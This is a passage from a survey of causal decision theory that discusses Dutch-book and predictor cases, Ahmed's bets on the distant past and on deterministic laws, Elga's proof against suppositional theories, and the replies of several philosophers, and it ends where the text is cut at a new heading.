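Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, finds the same pattern in another of Ahmed's cases. Pressing a button costs the agent $1 if a reliable predictor expected her to press it, and wins her $1 if he did not. Afterwards she can bet that he was right, winning $0.50 if he was and losing $1.50 if he was not. If she presses and then bets, she loses $0.50 whatever he predicted. Being sure that she will do this appears to be a stable state, or equilibrium. Being sure that she will not press but will bet is also an equilibrium, and it is worth $0.50 to her.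 Schwarz favours a version of CDT that tells her to reach the best available equilibrium, which avoids the loss. He thinks a more permissive version, which accepts any equilibrium, might allow the loss, but he is unsure, because an agent who is sure she will press might reason that if she did not, she would know the predictor had been wrong and would refuse the bet.

The best-equilibrium rule would also have the agent take only the opaque box in Spencer's version of Newcomb insurance, so these insurance cases work only against some versions of CDT. Neal adds that Newcomb insurance, unlike the ordinary Newcomb problem, would require fantastic technology, and that even then CDT leads the agent to a sensible choice once she resolves the instability. Oesterheld and Conitzer's offer is harder to dismiss as unrealistic, since it needs only a predictor slightly better than chance.

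### Can a causal agent refuse the boxes?

Refusing to bet against someone who knows more than you do is ordinarily prudent, but a buyer who refused for that reason here would not be following CDT. He already knows how the seller filled the boxes, and CDT still recommends buying. Oesterheld and Conitzer also remove the seller's advantage by having a third person make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to her to sell unopened. She then knows no more about their contents than the buyer does, yet CDT still recommends buying, and he still loses $0.25 on average.

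A buyer whom nobody can predict better than chance is safe, but few people are that unpredictable even when they try to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program, the seller can predict it completely by reading its code.

The buyer could toss a coin to decide which box to buy. If the seller cannot predict the toss and expects him to buy one box or the other, he finds the money half the time and makes 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average. Tossing the coin avoids the loss in the original offer, but CDT never requires it. As with the coin in Damascus, a random choice can at best tie with his favourite option, so a buyer who settles ties alphabetically also follows CDT, and he loses money. Adding a cent to one box may break the tie. The seller can also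 watch for coin-tossing and empty the boxes when she sees it. Tossing would then cause him to lose, so a buyer who follows CDT would pick a box himself and lose as before.

Deliberation to equilibrium doesn't stop him from buying either. Buying nothing always scores 0 and one of the boxes always scores at least $0.50, so as he deliberates he becomes surer that he will buy a box, and ends up undecided only about which one. If something the seller cannot predict determines which box he buys, he makes money, as he would by tossing a coin, but if she can foresee his choice, he loses. Schwarz's best-equilibrium rule doesn't help, because there is no better equilibrium to choose. A rule that permits only stable acts doesn't help either, since none of the buyer's three options is stable. For example, if he were sure that he would buy nothing, he would think that both boxes were probably full, so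 he would prefer to buy one.

He can refuse if his credences are imprecise. He might have a range of probabilities that box 1 contains the money, rather than a single one, because he has no settled view about what the seller expected him to do. He could then judge each option by the least favourable probability in the range. If the range for each box includes probabilities close to zero, buying either box looks like a loss of nearly $1, so he keeps his money. This rule still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is better on any probabilities. It would also recommend the envelope in the Frustrater, and the $1 coin in Damascus, because the coin gives an even chance of survival wherever Death is. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard it as a substantial but promising change to CDT, and Borchert (2023) also argues that imprecise credences deserve more attention in such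 cases. The rule would not recommend going up Olympus or pressing the button with the left hand, because those acts are dominated. But it would make people reject some good bets in ordinary life whenever their evidence was vague.

Another modification has the buyer carry out whatever plan CDT would have chosen before his first decision. This prevents the sure loss, because on Monday declining both offers is better than paying $0.20. But if the two boxes are his only decision, he still buys one. The modification also makes too much depend on when the first decision took place. Suppose someone decides whether to eat a peppermint the day before Newcomb's predictor examines her. Under the rule, she should later take one box, because a commitment made that day could still have influenced the prediction. If she never faces the peppermint decision, she should take both.

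The remaining reply accepts the loss but denies that it shows irrationality. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that some of the best-known arguments for maximising expected utility are themselves Dutch books, so it would be odd to trust Dutch books there but not when they count against causal decision theory. A causal theorist who accepts expected utility for other reasons can ignore this argument. It is harder for her to use Spencer's comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Newcomb insurance, the earlier and later selves rank the plans differently, but here the buyer still pays $0.20 on Monday even though his earlier and later selves can agree that buying nothing on Tuesday would be better.

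She can also repeat what causal theorists say about Newcomb's problem. Someone the seller expects to buy nothing is probably looking at two full boxes and walking away from a $2 profit, so people who decline have better opportunities and waste them. This reply is consistent with the rest of her theory. But the buyers who lose money also had a full box in front of them and could have left without paying. They knew before they bought that they would probably choose the empty one. A causal theorist who defends their choice has to accept that anyone who can predict such buyers slightly better than chance can profit from them on average, even though the buyers know exactly how the scheme works.

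## Betting on the distant past and the laws of nature

All the cases so far involve somebody who predicts the agent, or a copy of her that reasons the same way. Arif Ahmed's objection to CDT requires only determinism. If the remote past and the laws of nature together determine what an agent will do, someone can offer her a bet on that past.

Billy's offer to Suzie in *Causal Decision Theory is false* is a bet of this kind. Suzie, a soft determinist, believes that the past and the laws determine whatever she does but that she is free, at least in the sense that a decision theory should be able to guide her choices. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, and the actual laws of nature together determine that she now lowers her hand.

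| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raises her hand) | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 (lowers her hand) | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Nothing Suzie does now can affect how things were in 10 million BC. Ordinary counterfactuals keep that past as it was, and a tiny breach of the laws, such as one extra neuron firing, makes the difference to what she does. Lewis called this a small miracle. Her credence in P, call it p, is therefore the same for both acts:

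U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is. But if she raises her hand, the past did not determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1. She knows this before she chooses, so EDT recommends Bet 2.

P is true exactly when she lowers her hand, so p is her credence that she will take Bet 2. If she is 90% confident that she will, CDT gives a score of 8.9 to the bet she would certainly lose and −0.1 to the bet she would certainly win.

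The payoffs have the structure of a Newcomb problem with smaller sums. If P is true, Suzie is $11 better off whichever bet she takes, which corresponds to the million in the opaque box. Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether or not P is true, which corresponds to the visible thousand. Because the two sums are so close, EDT would recommend Bet 2 only if her act matched P more than 10/11 of the time (about 91%), and determinism makes the match perfect.

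Someone who takes both boxes even against an infallible predictor may therefore see nothing new here. Ahmed answers that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are divided, but everyone he asked about Suzie, in seminars and pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causal theorists among them insisted that CDT must recommend it too. He adds that hardly anyone seriously believes in an infallible predictor who rewards people for their next act, but many sensible people are determinists.

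He also redescribes Bet 1 as, in effect, a bet at ten to one that the laws of nature are about to break, and Bet 2 as a bet that they will hold, as Suzie is certain they will. She can win $10 by raising her hand only if the past and the laws required her to lower it, so she wins only if the laws fail.

A causal theorist could give up determinism, or deny that people whose acts are determined make choices. Ahmed replies that probabilistic laws would cause similar trouble. Suppose Q describes the distant past, and the laws make Q 20% likely given that an agent raises her hand and 80% likely given that she lowers it. Raising pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while lowering pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. Raising is $2 better either way, so CDT recommends it. Yet people who raise their hands lose $0.20 on average (0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1), while people who lower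 them gain $0.20. This version is much closer to an ordinary Newcomb problem, though, so a two-boxer has less reason to find CDT's advice embarrassing.

### Denying a theory one believes

Ahmed's companion case is about the laws of nature. In the version in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021), a scientist has strong evidence for D, a system of deterministic laws. She must end her paper by either endorsing or denying D, and she cares only about being right. Clearly she should endorse it, but CDT with ordinary counterfactuals recommends denying it.

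Suppose D is true and she will endorse it. Then the past and D together determine that she endorses it. If she had denied it, something would have happened that D rules out, so D would have been false and her denial correct. Similarly, if D is true and she will deny it, D would have been false if she had endorsed it. If D is false, we can assume it would be false whatever she did.

| | If she endorsed D | If she denied D |
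|---|---|---|
| D is true and she will endorse it | right | right |
| D is true and she will deny it | wrong | wrong |
| D is false | wrong | right |

Denying D is never worse and sometimes better. Suppose her credence in D is 0.9 and she thinks she is equally likely to endorse or deny it, whether or not it is true. Then endorsing D scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and denying it scores 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. The gap always equals the probability that D is false, so more evidence for D narrows the gap but never reverses it.

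Both problems arise because CDT tells an agent to hold fixed whatever she cannot influence, which includes the past and the laws of nature. But as Schwarz pointed out in *Decision-making under determinism*, the past and deterministic laws together entail what she does, so she cannot hold both fixed while varying her choice. McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, attributes this conflict to the standard theory of counterfactuals, which implies that if she had chosen differently, either the past or the laws would have been different.

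If she holds the past fixed, she treats the laws as depending on her act, and she denies theories she has good reason to believe. If she holds the laws fixed, she endorses D and takes Bet 2, but then she treats the past as depending on her act, which two-boxers refuse to do in Newcomb's problem.

### Elga's proof

One might hope that some cleverer version of CDT avoids both difficulties. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proved that a very wide class of theories cannot. He imagines an agent who can raise her hand or keep it down, and whose credence in a deterministic theory D is above one half. H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She faces one of two problems, with the same credences in each:

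- In *Betting on the laws*, raising her hand affirms D and keeping it down denies D. She gets 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong.
- In *Newcomb on the past*, she gets a benefit M if H is true, whatever she does. She also gets a benefit T if she keeps her hand down.

A causal theorist wants her to raise her hand in *Betting on the laws*, because she believes D. In *Newcomb on the past*, the theorist wants her to keep her hand down whatever M and T are, because keeping it down gains her T and cannot affect H.

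Elga's proof covers every "suppositional" theory. These theories score an act by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition that the agent performs the act. EDT, Lewis's theory, and Gibbard and Harper's are all suppositional, and they differ only in how supposing an act changes the probabilities. P↑ denotes the probabilities on the supposition that her hand goes up, and P↓ those on the supposition that it stays down. The proof, with its algebra slightly rearranged, goes as follows.

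1. If her hand goes up and D is true, H must be true. So P↑(D is true) ≤ P↑(H).
2. If H were more probable with her hand up than with it down, a large enough M would outweigh T, and she should raise it in *Newcomb on the past*. To avoid this, the theory needs P↑(H) ≤ P↓(H).
3. If her hand stays down and H is true, D must be false. So P↓(H) ≤ P↓(D is false).

Together these give

P↑(D is true) ≤ P↓(D is false).

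The left side is the score for affirming D, and the right side is the score for denying it. So a suppositional theory that implies she should always keep her hand down in *Newcomb on the past* can never rank affirming D above denying it, however strong her evidence for D.

If she holds the laws fixed and D has probability 0.9 under both suppositions, the same inequalities imply that H has a probability of at least 0.9 with her hand up and at most 0.1 with it down. With M at 1,000,000 and T at 1,000, raising her hand scores at least 900,000 and keeping it down scores at most 101,000.

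Evidential theorists give up nothing here, since EDT never recommended keeping her hand down. A causal theorist must give up either affirming D, two-boxing in *Newcomb on the past*, or suppositional theories. Elga, himself a causal theorist, finds defensible ways to give up each, but wishes he did not have to choose.

### What exactly is the bet?

In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz thinks that the laws present a real problem for CDT but the past does not. He argues that Suzie's bet seems so clear because of how Ahmed describes it.

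Ahmed first introduces P informally, as the proposition that the past causes Suzie to take Bet 2. Schwarz points out that this arguably means only that she will take Bet 2, and not by chance. On that reading, she could make P false by taking Bet 1, so P would be within her control and CDT would recommend Bet 2.

Ahmed's precise version refers to the laws of the *actual* world, which is ambiguous in another way. Schwarz illustrates this with a bet on the sentence "everything is just as it actually is". Betting on it pays $1 if it is true and loses $10 if false, while betting against it pays $10 if it is false and loses $1 if true. Nobody could lose by betting on it. But someone who expects to do so can reason that if she had bet against it, something would have been different from how it actually is, and she would have won $10. CDT then seems to advise betting against a logical truth. The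 mistake is to switch from the reading people give the sentence when they hear the bet described, on which it is true however things turn out, to one on which it describes a particular course of events in every detail. Schwarz thinks that "the laws of the actual world" invites the same confusion.

Someone also has to determine who has won the bet. If Billy does this by watching Suzie's hand, her winnings depend on what she does and not on the state of the world in 10 million BC. According to CDT, she should then lower her hand.

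We can remove all these difficulties by naming the theory of the laws, spelling out P as a list of possible past states, and supposing that Suzie simply cares which kind of state obtained. Elga's *Newcomb on the past* has roughly this form. CDT may then recommend that Suzie raise her hand, but Schwarz leans towards thinking this is right. The ancient state of the world is like a prediction that she will lower her hand. It would be good news if that prediction had been made, but she has no control over it.

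This makes Ahmed's survey of people in seminars and pubs weaker evidence, since his listeners may have imagined Billy paying out according to what he saw. It won't persuade anyone who still finds Bet 1 absurd in the cleaned-up version, and it doesn't help with the case of the scientist.

### Letting the past depend on the act

Cian Dorr argued in 2016, against Lewis, that if someone in a deterministic world had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past would have been different.

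In *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Schwarz describes one of Dorr's cases. Frank has devoted his life to defending a deterministic theory, which is in fact true, and he would hate to have devoted it to a falsehood. He would like to give $1,000 to charity but is fairly sure that he won't. On Lewis's account, if he gave the money, a law would be broken and the theory would be false. According to Gibbard and Harper's formula, he should therefore keep the money so that his life's work will not have been a mistake. This example is more damaging than a bet on the laws because the choice has nothing to do with physics.

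On Dorr's account, the theory would still be true if Frank gave the money away, so he can give it. The scientist should endorse D, and Suzie should take Bet 2, because P would have been false if she had raised her hand. CDT can still recommend two boxes in an ordinary Newcomb problem, since the differences in the past may be microscopic and need not change what the predictor put in the box. But in *Newcomb on the past*, the agent should raise her hand. A supporter of Dorr can say that giving up two-boxing is no great loss when the agent has such eccentric concerns about the year 1900.

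Dorr's account has a similar problem. Suppose Frank has instead devoted his life to an extremely specific hypothesis about the past. On Dorr's account, if Frank gave the money away, the past would have been different and the hypothesis might have been false, so he should keep the money. Schwarz admits that this case is more far-fetched, because hardly anyone devotes their life to a hypothesis about the exact state of the universe at some moment.

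His other objection is more basic. On Dorr's theory, if Suzie lowers her hand, the past is as she would like it to be, but her act doesn't cause it to be that way, and we couldn't praise her for bringing it about. If the point of CDT is to judge acts by what they bring about, it is hard to see why this should count in favour of lowering her hand. Schwarz still prefers Dorr's theory to EDT, and a theory can be useful without keeping every motive for CDT. But Dorr's theory does abandon the simplest argument for two-boxing, which is that nobody should treat the past as depending on what they do now.

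Another way to make the past depend on the act is to change the theory of causation. Some philosophers hold that a cause is essentially something an agent could use to control something else, and they count any correlation that survives free manipulation as causal. On this view Suzie's act influences the distant past, so CDT itself recommends Bet 2. Ahmed objects that if determinism is true, the view implies that every human act influences all the past events that determined it. He thinks the view is no longer a theory of causation, but he is content for anyone who disagrees to draw that surprising conclusion from his argument.

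The opposite approach counts only the causal consequences of an act, which is roughly how Howard Sobel defined expected utility. This helps Frank, whose life's work would not become a mistake *as a result* of his donation. But suppose Frank must tell Tim whether the theory is true, Tim will believe him, and Frank wants Tim to believe the truth. On Lewis's account, if Frank denied the theory, it would be false, and Tim would believe something true as a result of what Frank told him. So on this approach, Frank should still deny the theory. And if Frank simply cares about telling the truth, this approach ignores that, because whether his words are true is not an effect of his saying them.

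### Leaving out what the laws forbid

In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) keep ordinary counterfactuals but allow an agent to ignore some of them. Simone can accept a bet that wins her a car worth $10,000 if the past was a certain way and loses her $10 if it was not. She is 99% sure it was, so accepting seems to have an expected value of 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. But she knows that such a past, together with the laws, determines that she will not accept, so she can only lose the bet if she accepts it.

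Simone can truly say "if the past was like that, I would win a car by betting". Sandgren and Williamson argue that she should not act on this, because a world in which she won the car would be one in which the laws were broken, and hoping for that is wishful thinking. Their Selective Causal Decision Theory has three steps:

1. Exclude every combination of an act and a dependency hypothesis that would violate the laws.
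2. For each act, share out the probability among the hypotheses that remain.
3. Calculate causal expected utility with the new probabilities, and choose the act with the highest score.

For Suzie, the laws rule out raising her hand when P is true and lowering it when P is false. Bet 1 can therefore only lose her $1, and Bet 2 can only win her $1. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, taking both boxes and finding the million is unlikely, but the chooser does not know that it would violate any law. She therefore cannot rule out any outcome, and she should take both boxes.

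Ahmed had considered a similar proposal, in which Suzie crosses out the two impossible outcomes. He objected that CDT by its nature gives weight to what would happen if an agent acted otherwise, even when she is certain that this is not what actually happens. Sandgren and Williamson answer that only the comparison of acts has to be causal, and that an agent may first decide which outcomes are worth comparing. They also deny that their proposal is EDT in disguise, since it excludes an outcome because the laws forbid it, not because the act is evidence against it. Both reasons have the same effect in Suzie's case, but the difference matters for people who face a good predictor that the laws do not guarantee to be right.

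It is less clear how sure an agent has to be that an outcome would break the laws. If she needs complete certainty, the theory will seldom help, since no sensible person is completely certain of a deterministic theory. Suppose P matches Suzie's act 99% of the time. Under this requirement she should again take Bet 1, although people who take it lose an average of $0.89 and people who take Bet 2 gain an average of $0.89. If high confidence is enough, there must be a threshold, perhaps a vague one, at which her best act suddenly changes. Sandgren and Williamson also consider letting her exclude whatever she *knows* would break the laws, and do not choose between these options.

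Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, agrees that their theory handles Ahmed's cases and allows determined agents to deliberate, but doubts that it recommends two-boxing in every Newcomb problem. The following case supports this doubt. Suppose the predictor worked out its forecast from the laws and a complete description of the past, and the chooser knows that a wrong forecast would therefore break the laws. The selective rule excludes the outcomes in which she takes both boxes and finds the million, or takes one and finds nothing. Taking one box then scores 1,000,000 and taking both scores 1,000, so on their theory she should take one.

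Ahmed had tried to extend this result to all predictors. He suggested that a predictor with 99% accuracy is like a lottery with a 99% chance of a predictor who is certain to be right and a 1% chance of one who is certain to be wrong. If the selective rule applied to each of these, it would recommend taking one box in every Newcomb problem. Sandgren and Williamson reply that "the predictor is certain to be right" is not a dependency hypothesis, because it does not settle what each act would bring about. This is correct on Lewis's definition, but it makes their advice depend on how an agent divides up the possibilities, which they accept.

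Boris Kment proposes a related rule in *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023). As Elga describes an earlier version, an agent evaluates each act on the assumption that it is compatible with every truth she cannot influence. If she thinks those truths leave her choice open, the assumption changes nothing, and she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But if she is certain that they determine her choice, only the act she will actually perform is compatible with them. Assuming that an act is compatible with them then amounts to assuming that she performs it, so the rule becomes EDT. Kment accepts that which theory a person should follow can depend on whether she thinks her acts are determined. He thinks his rule gives the right answers in both Newcomb's cases and Ahmed's, but a convinced determinist who followed it would take only one box from an ordinary predictor.

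### Holding both fixed in an impossible world

The selective rule was not meant to deal with the scientist on its own. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren argue that she should divide the possibilities by whether D is true. If her credence in D is 0.9, endorsing D scores 0.9 and denying it scores 0.1. This division is hard to justify, because on Lewis's account D might be false if she acted differently.

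They suggest using impossible worlds, which Daniel Nolan had already applied to counterfactuals of this kind. If the past and D determine that she endorses D, only an impossible world can have the same past and the same laws but a different choice. If such worlds count as the closest ones in which she acts otherwise, then both the past and the laws would be the same whatever she did.

Such a theory cannot treat all impossible worlds as equally close to ours. In some of them every statement is true, and if one of those counted as close, any counterfactual could come out true. Williamson and Sandgren therefore assume that worlds with more impossibilities are generally further from ours. On their account, the closest world in which the scientist denies D contains one impossibility, when she departs from what the laws require, and is otherwise as orderly as it can be.

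This escapes Elga's proof, because two steps of the proof assume that impossible combinations have zero probability. The agent can now affirm D in *Betting on the laws* and keep her hand down in *Newcomb on the past*. However, the approach again implies that Suzie should take Bet 1, since she now has to consider the outcome where she raises her hand while P is true, which would win her $10. Williamson and Sandgren therefore combine this approach with the selective rule.

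A causal theorist who uses impossible worlds can no longer object to FDT merely because it asks agents to suppose the impossible. She can still say that her impossibilities are small and confined to one moment, which probably makes them easier to define precisely than a change in mathematics.

Williamson and Sandgren offer an alternative that avoids impossible worlds. The scientist presumably wants her paper to be right about the actual world. Whether the *actual* world obeys D does not vary with what she might have done, so she can treat D as fixed without supposing anything impossible. Schwarz found this feature of the word "actual" misleading in Suzie's bet, but here it gives the sensible answer. Williamson and Sandgren admit that this approach goes wrong in cases designed to prevent this reading, unless she also requires the possibilities she considers to be independent of her act.

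### Credences that change during deliberation

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) accepts Elga's algebra but denies that it refutes CDT. The agent starts with the same credences in both problems, but as she deliberates, the prizes affect what she expects to do, and therefore what she thinks D predicts about her. Her credences may therefore differ between the two problems by the time she acts, and Elga's proof shows only that no single set of credences supports both choices.

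Fusco models this with a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. An excellent predictor has left her $10 in Hoboken if the predictor expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if the predictor expected her to go. The woman starts out 75% confident that she will stay, so staying has an expected value of 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going has an expected value of 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. On Skyrms's model of deliberation, she becomes increasingly confident that she will stay, and she stays. Fusco's own version would also permit her to go, since once on her way she would come to expect the $15.

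Now suppose instead that the predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if he or she expected the agent to stay, and that another $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. This is a Newcomb problem, and under CDT the agent should go. She began both problems with the same credences, but she ends the first sure that she will stay and the second sure that she will go.

The example shows that the same starting credences can lead to different final ones. It is less clear that this helps with the laws. Elga's inequality holds whatever credences the agent ends up with. If she is certain that she will affirm D, but still holds the past fixed when she considers denying it, she must suppose that denying it would break a law and make D false. Denying D then scores at least as well as affirming it, as before. To prefer affirming D, she must let the past vary with her act in *Betting on the laws* while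 holding it fixed in *Newcomb on the past*. A change in her credences does not explain why she may treat the two problems differently. Fusco deliberately says little about how supposition works, and grants at the outset that the agent should affirm D when she faces that problem alone.

Elga considered a theory that openly uses different suppositions in different problems. The agent would hold the laws fixed when betting on the laws, and the past fixed when she cares about the past. He thinks such a theory would have difficulty with problems that combine the two. In one such problem, keeping her hand down earns the agent $1,000, being right about D earns her $2,000, and she also cares about the state of the world in 1900. Fusco points out that keeping her hand down no longer dominates, so a causal theorist can recommend either act. That removes the threat to two-boxing, but the agent still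 needs to know what to hold fixed before she can score either act.

### Does causal decision theory have nothing to say?

Other causal theorists deny that these are real decisions. In discussing infallible predictors, Sobel argued that an agent who knows that only one act is possible cannot consistently regard both acts as open. But every determinist believes that only one of her acts is compatible with the past and the laws. Sobel's argument would therefore imply that no consistent determinist ever makes a decision, which few causal theorists want to accept.

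Joyce's version is more careful. He thinks an agent can make a real decision as long as the possibilities she has to distinguish do not settle what she will do. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to consider only whether it will rain. Suzie has to consider whether the past determined her act, because her payoffs depend on it. Each possibility she considers leaves her only one act, so whatever she does, she could not have done better.

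According to Fusco, Joyce concludes that an agent whose payoffs depend on a deterministic theory can in practice ignore the possibility that the theory is true, because she would then have no choice to make. She should consider only what would be best if it were false. For the scientist, this has the unwelcome result that she should deny D even though she is 90% sure it is true, because denying it is best if it is false. Schwarz notes that Joyce does defend denying it.

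Sandgren and Williamson object that merely caring about whether one's act was determined should not turn a decision into something else. They also give a case in which each possibility rules out one of three acts but leaves the other two open:

| | P (rules out act 1) | Q (rules out act 2) | R (rules out act 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Act 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

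The agent has a real choice here by any standard. If she thinks P very probable, ordinary CDT recommends act 1 to win 100, which she can receive only by breaking the laws of nature. Anyone who actually performs act 1 gets nothing, and anyone who performs one of the other acts gets 10. Refusing to advise her would be silly, and the selective rule gives the obvious advice to perform one of the other acts.

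CDT may also give no advice because of its mathematics, rather than because of a view about what counts as a decision. Schwarz notes that Skyrms's formulation of CDT already gives no advice about affirming or denying the laws. He is tempted to say that there is no fact about what an agent should do in the problems about the past and the laws, because the operation of supposing an act is not defined for the propositions involved. This position is consistent and avoids giving bad advice, but it also omits obviously good advice and is hard to reconcile with his own judgement that someone who has strong evidence for a theory and wants to tell the truth should surely affirm it.

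### Two-boxing and the sensible bets together

The table shows what several decision theories recommend to someone who is nearly certain of a particular deterministic theory. It assumes that near-certainty is enough for the selective rule, and that the predictor in the ordinary Newcomb problem is good but that no law guarantees its success.

| | Ordinary Newcomb problem | *Newcomb on the past* | A theory she believes | Suzie's bet |
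|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals | Both boxes | Hand down | Deny | Bet 1 |
| CDT with Dorr's counterfactuals | Both boxes | Hand up | Affirm | Bet 2 |
| CDT with impossible worlds | Both boxes | Hand down | Affirm | Bet 1 |
| The same, with the selective rule | Both boxes | Hand up | Affirm | Bet 2 |
| Kment's rule | One box | Hand up | Affirm | Bet 2 |
| EDT | One box | Hand up | Affirm | Bet 2 |

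No theory here combines keeping her hand down with taking Bet 2, and it would be hard for any theory to do so. Both problems offer a benefit that depends on the distant past and a smaller one that depends on the act. If dominance justifies keeping her hand down in one, it also justifies taking Bet 1 in the other.

A causal theorist can still take both boxes in ordinary Newcomb problems, affirm the theories she believes and choose Bet 2. Both Dorr's counterfactuals and impossible worlds combined with the selective rule allow this. Either way, she must accept that an act can be right even though another would have paid more with the same past. She then needs a reason to treat yesterday's forecast differently from the state of the world in 10 million BC. Sandgren and Williamson can say that a mistaken forecast would break no law, and Dorr's supporters can say that the forecast would probably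 have been the same whatever she did. Both reasons work well if the predictor relies on psychology or statistics, but they are much weaker if it calculated its forecast from the laws and the complete state of the world, because the forecast is then linked to her choice almost as tightly as the past is.

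## Cases that test whether causation is the right relation

According to most of the objections so far, CDT tracks causation but ignores other kinds of dependence. In 2023 the philosopher Brian Hedden argued that causation is the wrong relation even in everyday decisions, where nobody has predicted or copied the agent. He would replace CDT with counterfactual decision theory, which uses Gibbard and Harper's formula to evaluate each act by what would happen if the agent performed it, whether or not the act would cause that outcome.

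### A broken window and a walk before dinner

One of Hedden's cases, as Gallow recounts it, involves overdetermination, in which an act causes something that would have happened anyway. A woman wants a window broken and doesn't care how. Someone else has just thrown a rock that will break it. If she throws one too, her rock will deflect the first and break the window instead. Suppose that a broken window is worth 10 to her and the effort of throwing is worth −1.

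| | Value of what the act causes | Value of what she would end up with |
|---|---|---|
| Throws | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Does not throw | 0 | 10 |

A strictly causal rule credits an act with whatever it causes, so it recommends throwing. A counterfactual rule recommends not throwing, which is clearly right because she would get what she wants without the effort.

Another of his cases involves constitution, in which an act is part of the good that the agent wants. A man has an hour before dinner and can go for a walk or sit at home. He likes walking for its own sake, and he would rather have cake than jello for dessert. The cook has already made dinner, so his choice has no effect on dessert. Let the walk be worth 2 and the cake 2, and suppose he thinks cake and jello equally likely. A strictly causal rule gives him no reason to walk, since a walk does not cause itself. But if he walked,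 he would have his walk, so the counterfactual rule gives

walk: ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3

sit at home: ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1.

If both verdicts are right, an act's causing something good is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to have a reason to do it.

### What the founders of the theory meant

Hedden accepts that every existing version of CDT implies that the woman shouldn't throw, but he objects that this conflicts with the theory's guiding idea, that acts matter for the good they cause. Gallow replies that this was never really the guiding idea. He distinguishes token causation, which relates particular events and matters for responsibility, from causal influence, which concerns whether one thing makes a difference to another and matters for choice. If the woman throws, her throw causes the window to break, and people can rightly blame her for it. But whether she throws has no influence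 on whether it breaks, so she has no control over that.

On this reading, the usual summary of CDT, that an agent should choose the act with the best causal consequences, is slightly wrong. It works in ordinary cases because most people control most of what they cause. Gallow admits that Lewis and Skyrms sometimes wrote as if they meant token causation, but finds that they wrote about influence and control far more often.

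The walk is no problem for Lewis's formula either, because the formula multiplies the probability of each dependency hypothesis by the value of the act and the hypothesis together. If the hypotheses are simply that dessert is cake and that it is jello, the formula gives 3 and 1, as before. Hedden suggests that a dependency hypothesis might also specify which act the man performs, since an act does not depend causally on itself. Some combinations of act and hypothesis would then be contradictory, and the formula would give no answer. Gallow answers that Hedden conflates two definitions. Skyrms's hypotheses describe the factors outside the agent's influence, and Lewis's describe how the things the agent cares about depend on what he does. Neither definition includes the act, and Lewis explicitly required every option to be compatible with every dependency hypothesis.

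Gallow also cites textual evidence that the theory was counterfactual from the start. The formulas of Stalnaker and of Gibbard and Harper contain counterfactuals and do not mention causes. Lewis proposed, more tentatively than his main thesis, that the dependency hypotheses are exactly the combinations of counterfactuals stating what the chances would be under each act. Sobel used conditionals about what might happen, with a given chance, if the agent acted in a certain way. Joyce called decision making "an essentially subjunctive endeavor". Skyrms is the partial exception. He found English counterfactuals too ambiguous to build on, but he accepted both Gibbard and Harper's theory and Lewis's once he had analyzed the counterfactuals in his own way. Gallow says that Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce kept the word "causal" partly so that philosophers with different accounts of causation could all accept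 the theory.

This answers Hedden's two cases, because neither counts against CDT if it is a theory of influence. In that case, much of the disagreement is about what to call the theory. Hedden says his only objection to Joyce's version is terminological.

### What remains in dispute

One substantive disagreement is about whether there are facts about what the chances would be if an agent performed a given act. Lewis assumed that there are, though he allowed that there may be no fact about which outcome the act would have. Hedden thinks that anyone who doubts that there are facts about outcomes should also doubt that there are facts about chances. Joyce similarly thinks that if a woman had one more child than she ever actually has, there is no definite chance that the child would become a dentist. Joyce and Sobel therefore replace Lewis's counterfactual chances with a more general rule for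 spreading the probability of each possible world over the worlds in which the agent performs the act. Where the chances are definite, this rule usually gives the same scores as Lewis's.

Philosophers also disagree about which counterfactuals to use. Skyrms stipulates that his hold fixed everything the act does not influence, while Hedden wants ordinary English ones. The two could differ for a determinist if English lets the remote past vary with her act and Skyrms's reading does not. Hedden is neutral on whether English does. The account may also be circular. If influence depends on what would happen under each act, and the right reading of "would" holds fixed whatever the act does not influence, then neither idea explains the other. The theory can still use them together, but it cannot justify its choice of counterfactuals by appealing to an independent notion of influence.

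Gallow uses an example from quantum physics to show that someone can have some control over whether two things both happen without having control over either one individually. A physicist can prepare two photons so that their polarisations match or so that they differ, and then send both towards a filter. Either way, each photon has a 50% chance of passing, so she has no control over whether the first passes or over whether the second does. But the chance that both pass is 41% if the polarisations match and 9% if they differ, so she has some control over whether both pass. Gallow uses the example against an inference in a third case of Hedden's, which resembles Suzie's bet. Even if an agent has no control over the distant past and none over the laws, it does not automatically follow that she has no control over what they jointly entail.

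### Does the counterfactual theory let logical dependence in?

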